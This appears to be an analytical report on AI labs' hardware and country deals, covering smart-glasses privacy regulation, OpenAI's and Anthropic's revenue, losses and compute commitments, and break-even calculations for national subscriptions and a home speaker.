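CNIL, the French privacy regulator, surveyed 2,128 adults in January 2026 and found that 67% thought smart glasses put privacy at risk (*Smart glasses*). A 2024 Monash University survey of more than 1,000 Australians found that owners thought the glasses improved their self-image and social ties, while non-users feared for their privacy (*Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns*).

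### Confiding in a machine

People may confide in a machine even when they are worried. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had adults answer health questions from an animated on-screen interviewer. Those who believed software controlled it were less afraid to disclose things and showed sadness more openly than those who believed a person did. This could help somebody who is too embarrassed to see a doctor, but it also means a home speaker may collect secrets its owner has told nobody else.

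The best evidence on emotional reliance comes from a four-week experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI (Fang et al., 2025), which randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one. At first, people who used a voice seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Four weeks is also short compared with the years a household might keep a smart speaker.

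### Is existing law enough?

Meta says its glasses protect bystanders because a light signals when they are recording, other technology stops wearers from covering the light, and photos and videos stay on the device unless the wearer shares them with the company (Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses*). Hamburg's investigators still managed to cover the light and record, either by using certain stickers and paints or by covering it after recording had begun. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reports that Meta has since blocked one way of covering the light.

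Keeping data on the device is the best of these protections, because the lab can't store, leak or train on data it never receives. But this isn't possible for the most useful features. To answer Anna's question about her guest, for example, the device has to send the recording to the lab.

The law firm Noerr argues in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* that the GDPR already permits private use of camera glasses. Regulators who disagree rely heavily on a 2014 European ruling against a Czech homeowner whose fixed camera continuously filmed the street. Noerr thinks this is a poor guide to a portable camera that somebody uses occasionally. It also compares the dispute with Germany's resistance to Google Street View, which most neighbouring countries accepted. The argument is reasonable for a tourist's video, but it doesn't cover what Meta or a lab does with the video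 afterwards.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, has also expressed confidence in the existing rules. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that they often fail in practice because a person has to know about a recording before she can object to it, and then has to approach the wearer and ask them to delete it. Virkkunen has a point about the text of the law, since the GDPR gives Maria plenty of rights. But better warnings and automatic deletion would help Maria more than another right she doesn't know she can use.

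California's legislature passed a bill that would have required companies to put a recording light or similar signal on wearable devices from 2028, banned tools for hiding it, and punished secret recording in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). He called its definition of a recording device too broad and said the state already bans recording people in private places without consent, but he agreed that the devices threaten privacy (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*).

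Another objection to the bill was that someone could do the same thing with a phone without breaking the new law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* therefore argued that it regulated the technology rather than the harm. That is a fair criticism of the penalties for wearers, since secret filming in a changing room is just as harmful with a phone. It is less convincing as a criticism of the required signal, because people usually have to hold up a phone to film, which others can notice, while filming with glasses takes no such gesture. The bill wouldn't have helped Maria anyway, since it covered wearable devices and Anna's speaker sits on a table.

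## Do country deals and devices make commercial sense for a lab?

OpenAI would have to sell tens of millions of home speakers to earn back what it paid for io, even before counting the costs that privacy law adds. Country deals are less risky because most commit a lab to very little, but they also bring in little money directly. They mainly help a lab win business customers and outside capital. OpenAI needs both, since it expects to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it takes in.

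### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at $13.5 billion, including staff pay in shares, against $567 million at Anthropic. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even though it forecasts that revenue will triple from about $35 billion to $105 billion.

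That forecast looks optimistic. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The quarter was also running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

A simpler explanation for Anthropic's loss is that the company spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice and recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Excluding only the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

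OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to buy far more compute than they can currently afford. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Anthropic's total is $900.9 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that only about half of it falls before the end of 2030. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. OpenAI must need at least as much, and it is starting from lower revenue.

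Foreign customers already matter to Anthropic. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Malay Mail (2025) reported in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude was abroad. Both figures can be true because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Sacra's *Anthropic* attributes 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to subscriptions and the rest to payments for metered use.

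Neither lab appears to have published the share of its revenue that comes from governments.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Computing commitments to 2030 | About $750 billion | $451.6 billion |
| Computing commitments after 2030 | – | About $449 billion |
| Share of revenue from outside the US | – | About a third (2025) |
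| Share of revenue from governments | – | – |
| Source | Dina; Radar Digital | Rijo; EconoTimes; Eastmoney |

### The case for country deals

Governments can help OpenAI more by moving free users onto paid plans than by finding new users, because they can buy subscriptions for people who would never pay for their own. ChatGPT already had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, so signing up all of Malta's roughly 550,000 people would add about 0.05%, and many of them were probably using it already.

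A government can also be a good *reference customer*, one that a seller mentions when it approaches others. A hospital that hesitates to give a chatbot access to its records may be more willing if the health ministry already uses one. Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). If a public contract helps win a few large companies as customers, those sales could be worth more than the contract. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that public contracts lead to such sales, though its applied AI lab in Singapore seems designed to produce them.

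The largest sums are in data centres. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE should cost about $30 billion, most of which OpenAI doesn't have to raise. But OpenAI will presumably pay for the capacity it uses, so the Emirati money postpones much of its spending rather than replacing it. The arrangement could still save OpenAI money. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, while a company backed by Abu Dhabi can borrow on much better terms and could pass on some of the benefit in lower charges. However, $30 billion is only 4% of OpenAI's $750 billion in commitments, so it would take many such partners to change its financial position.

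Political goodwill is much harder to value. A lab that helps Washington sell American technology may find officials more receptive when it needs an export licence, and a grateful host government may speed up planning permission. But goodwill has limits, since OpenAI's country programme didn't stop the US government from asking the company to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI also probably lost some goodwill in Britain when it paused a project that ministers had celebrated.

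### What would a national subscription earn?

Suppose a government wants to give ChatGPT Plus to one million people. OpenAI would surely offer a discount, here assumed to be 75%.

- List price: 1,000,000 × $20 × 12 months = $240 million a year
- Discounted price: 1,000,000 × $5 × 12 months = $60 million a year

OpenAI doesn't publish what it costs to serve a subscriber, but its accounts give a rough upper limit for an average user. Its third-quarter revenue plus its operating loss gives total costs of $23.5 billion, or $94 billion a year. Divided among a billion weekly users, that is $94 each a year, or about $8 a month. Serving an average user must cost much less, because the total includes salaries, training new models and work for businesses. But paying subscribers use ChatGPT more heavily than most people, so $8 a month is a cautious assumption for a regular user.

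- If all 1,000,000 people use it regularly: 1,000,000 × $8 × 12 = $96 million, a loss of $36 million
- If 400,000 do: 400,000 × $8 × 12 = $38.4 million, a surplus of $21.6 million

OpenAI breaks even at 625,000 regular users. Below that number it profits from unused subscriptions, so it earns more when citizens don't use the service the government wants them to use. Charging only for active users would remove this conflict, and the government would stop paying for unused accounts.

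A national deal also replaces subscriptions people were already buying. If 50,000 of the million had been paying full price, OpenAI would lose $12 million a year, more than half of the surplus in the second case. A deal therefore makes the most commercial sense in countries where few people pay $20 a month. Those are often poorer countries, whose governments can least afford it.

Even a profitable deal would be tiny compared with OpenAI's losses. At $5 per person per month, OpenAI would need deals covering about 29 million people to add 5% to its expected 2026 revenue. A deal covering all of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents would be worth $660 million a year at that price. OpenAI promised in 2025 that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but it didn't mention a price or say who would pay.

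### The case for a device

OpenAI would choose the default assistant on its own speaker, which is valuable because most people keep whatever a product comes with. The assistant would also learn about the household's routines, diets and shopping, which would make it more helpful and make a rival's speaker seem less useful by comparison. Somebody who has spent $300 on a speaker also has a reason to keep the subscription that makes it useful.

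Knowing more about users could also help OpenAI sell advertising. In August its advertising business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year, or about $1 per weekly user. Advertisers would probably pay more to reach a household that has just run out of coffee. But owners may resent a speaker that uses their conversations to sell things.

A kitchen speaker only partly frees a lab from gatekeepers, because the speaker's owner still carries a phone. TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI hopes eventually to build hardware that could replace smartphones. Success would remove the remaining dependence, but Amazon and Microsoft both tried to enter the phone market and gave up, despite having far more money than OpenAI has now.

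### How many speakers would pay for io?

If OpenAI sells each speaker for $300 at a 30% gross margin, it has $90 left from each sale after the cost of making the speaker.

- $300 × 30% = $90 per speaker
- $6.5 billion ÷ $90 = about 72 million speakers

EssilorLuxottica and Meta sold more than 7 million pairs of glasses in 2025. At that pace, OpenAI would take about ten years to sell 72 million speakers. If each speaker sold for $400, the top of the price range Bloomberg reported, and the margin stayed the same, the number of speakers would fall to 54 million.

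This calculation leaves out the cost of answering questions. Under the earlier assumptions for an AI speaker, a household that asks 50 questions a day might cost OpenAI $37 a year. Over two years that is $74, which would leave $16 of the original $90, so OpenAI would have to sell about 406 million speakers. Without extra income after the sale, the product barely makes commercial sense.

Extra subscriptions change the result. Suppose the speaker leads some buyers to start a $20-a-month subscription, or to keep one they would have cancelled, for two years. If OpenAI keeps half of that money after paying to run its models, including for the speaker's answers, each of these buyers brings in another $240. Every other buyer, including those who would have subscribed anyway, still costs OpenAI $74.

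| Buyers with an extra subscription | Average profit per speaker | Speakers needed to recover $6.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 | 406 million |
| One in four | $94.50 | 69 million |
| One in two | $173 | 38 million |
| All | $330 | 20 million |

The best case is unrealistic because the people most likely to buy the speaker already pay for ChatGPT. One in four might be achievable, but that would only roughly offset the cost of answers. These figures exclude advertising, shops' commissions and engineers' salaries.

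The calculation counts more against buying io than against launching the speaker. OpenAI has already paid for io, mostly in shares, so cancelling the speaker wouldn't recover the $6.5 billion. A launch now makes commercial sense if future sales cover future costs, which they could do at much lower volumes. Making 5 million speakers at $210 each would put only about $1 billion of cash at risk before the first sale, around 2% of what OpenAI expects to burn this year.

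Consumer hardware can still become very expensive if a company keeps trying. Meta's headset and glasses division lost more than $70 billion between 2021 and 2025, mostly while demand for virtual reality was low. Meta could cover those losses with its advertising profits, but OpenAI has no comparable business.

### Do competition rules make a device less necessary?

Apple's standard commission on a subscription bought inside an iPhone app is 30% in the first year and 15% after that, or $6 and then $3 a month on a $20 monthly subscription. A lab like OpenAI can avoid the fee without building a speaker, by selling subscriptions on its own website, and courts and regulators have made it easier to send customers there. In April 2025 an American judge, ruling in a case brought by the games company Epic, barred Apple from charging commission when users buy through links to outside websites. An appeals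 court said in December that Apple may charge some commission on those purchases. The EU fined Apple €500 million in 2025 for restricting such links.

Access to the phone's functions is a more serious problem for an assistant. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to give other companies free access to the functions their own products use. In March 2025 the European Commission told Apple how to do this for connected devices, covering functions such as notifications, easy pairing and fast data transfer. Apple challenged the decision in court.

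If Apple has to comply, OpenAI's speaker might pair with an iPhone in the EU as easily as Apple's own speaker does. In the US, pairing would depend on what Apple chose to allow. Apple could also withhold a feature from everyone in the EU, as it has done with iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac.

In January 2026 the Commission also opened proceedings to specify how Google must share Android functions with Gemini's competitors. Access to those functions could help ChatGPT more than a speaker would, because people already carry their phones. If an assistant can read the screen and act inside other apps, its user has less need for a separate device.

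In the American case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the company had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. Google paid Apple $20 billion for this in 2022 alone. Mehta's remedies, announced in September 2025, ban exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app. He later limited default contracts to one year. Both Google and the government appealed.

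OpenAI can now compete each year for a place on phones such as Samsung's, but it has to outbid Google, a much richer company that can still pay to be the default. Google paid Apple three times as much for 2022 as OpenAI paid for io. By that comparison, io looks cheap if it eventually produces a device people use as much as a phone, but expensive if it produces a kitchen speaker.

These rules reduce a lab's need for its own device to reach people, especially in Europe, and make a speaker that works alongside a phone more practical. But they don't make ChatGPT the default assistant, so a lab that wants that position still has to pay for it or make its own hardware.

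### How the fall in AI shares affects financing

Shares in AI companies fell broadly in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about AI spending and tougher regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time, and it cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered the valuation it wanted to $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Dina reports that two investors said OpenAI might have to list its shares at a lower valuation unless market sentiment improves quickly. The market was only part of the problem, since investors also complained that OpenAI's accounts were hard to follow.

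Anthropic had better timing. It listed in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, raised at least $81 billion, and is still worth about $1.4 trillion. It can therefore keep building for some time without raising more money from investors.

When markets are weak, outside funding is more attractive to OpenAI but harder to find, because private developers such as Nscale borrow from the same nervous lenders. A Gulf state can keep investing its oil and gas income when banks and funds hold back, which strengthens its position when it negotiates with OpenAI over prices or the location of a data centre. Lower share prices also make another acquisition like io more expensive, because OpenAI would have to give the sellers a larger stake.

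### A lasting advantage, a distraction or a way to share the bill?

Supporters of expansion can point to how easily customers change models. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as each new release changes which model is better. If a lead in quality lasts only months, a lab has good reason to want customers who switch less often, such as a school system or a household with its speaker in the kitchen. Google already has this kind of advantage. Its Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, and it can add the model to Search, Android and Chrome without another company's permission. But Google built those products over two decades, and neither a non-binding memorandum nor an unreleased speaker gives OpenAI anything similar yet.

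Others think OpenAI is doing too much. Landymore argues that its broad, consumer-focused approach has been less cost-effective than Anthropic's concentration on businesses. PitchBook (2026) finds that Anthropic generates $0.37 of annualised revenue for each dollar of capital, compared with OpenAI's $0.16. But speakers and memoranda explain little of this difference, because they account for a small part of OpenAI's spending, and its main expense is compute. A stronger objection is that executives preparing a speaker and negotiating with ministries could be trying to win back programmers from Claude, though nobody outside the company can measure the effect of this distraction.

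A third view is that country deals let a lab move spending onto other companies' balance sheets. This describes OpenAI's overseas data centres well and explains how OpenAI could leave the British project so cheaply. But a lab without a lease has no claim on the building, as OpenAI found when Microsoft took the space in Norway.

Anthropic's experience shows the drawbacks of both long compute contracts and short-notice purchases. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company had to pay about 80% of an earlier $518 billion in commitments whether or not it used the compute, which is dangerous if demand falls. But in the third quarter Anthropic also needed capacity at short notice and paid significantly more than under its long contracts. OpenAI's flexibility abroad is worth having while money is tight, though it may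 lead to higher rents later.

### How the labs' strategies compare

OpenAI has the most to gain from a consumer device, because it has the largest consumer audience of any independent lab. The research firm Emarketer forecasts that 36.6% of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, against 27.4% for Gemini and 5.4% for Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI needs a way to earn more from them. It could sell them a speaker, but advertising is simpler, already brings in money and requires no manufacturing.

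Anthropic has much less reason to make a speaker. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott calls Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", and a speaker is unlikely to change that. Anthropic's main gatekeepers are cloud companies. Eastmoney's *Anthropic收入结构曝光* (2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon and Google, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on those sales of $2.16 billion, or roughly 16%, which is close to Apple's lower commission. Country deals could help a little if ministries bought directly from Anthropic, but many governments prefer to buy through a cloud company they already use.

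Anthropic's narrower approach also carries a risk. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and large buyers can switch models quickly. A few long government contracts would make its income steadier, even at lower prices.

Google and Meta can use devices to support businesses that already make money. Google can sell a speaker for $100 because it also earns from search, advertising and subscriptions. It also makes its own AI chips, which should reduce the cost of each answer. Meta can accept a thin margin on the Muse Charm if the device keeps people using its services. OpenAI's speaker would have to compete with both while OpenAI pays other companies for most of its compute.
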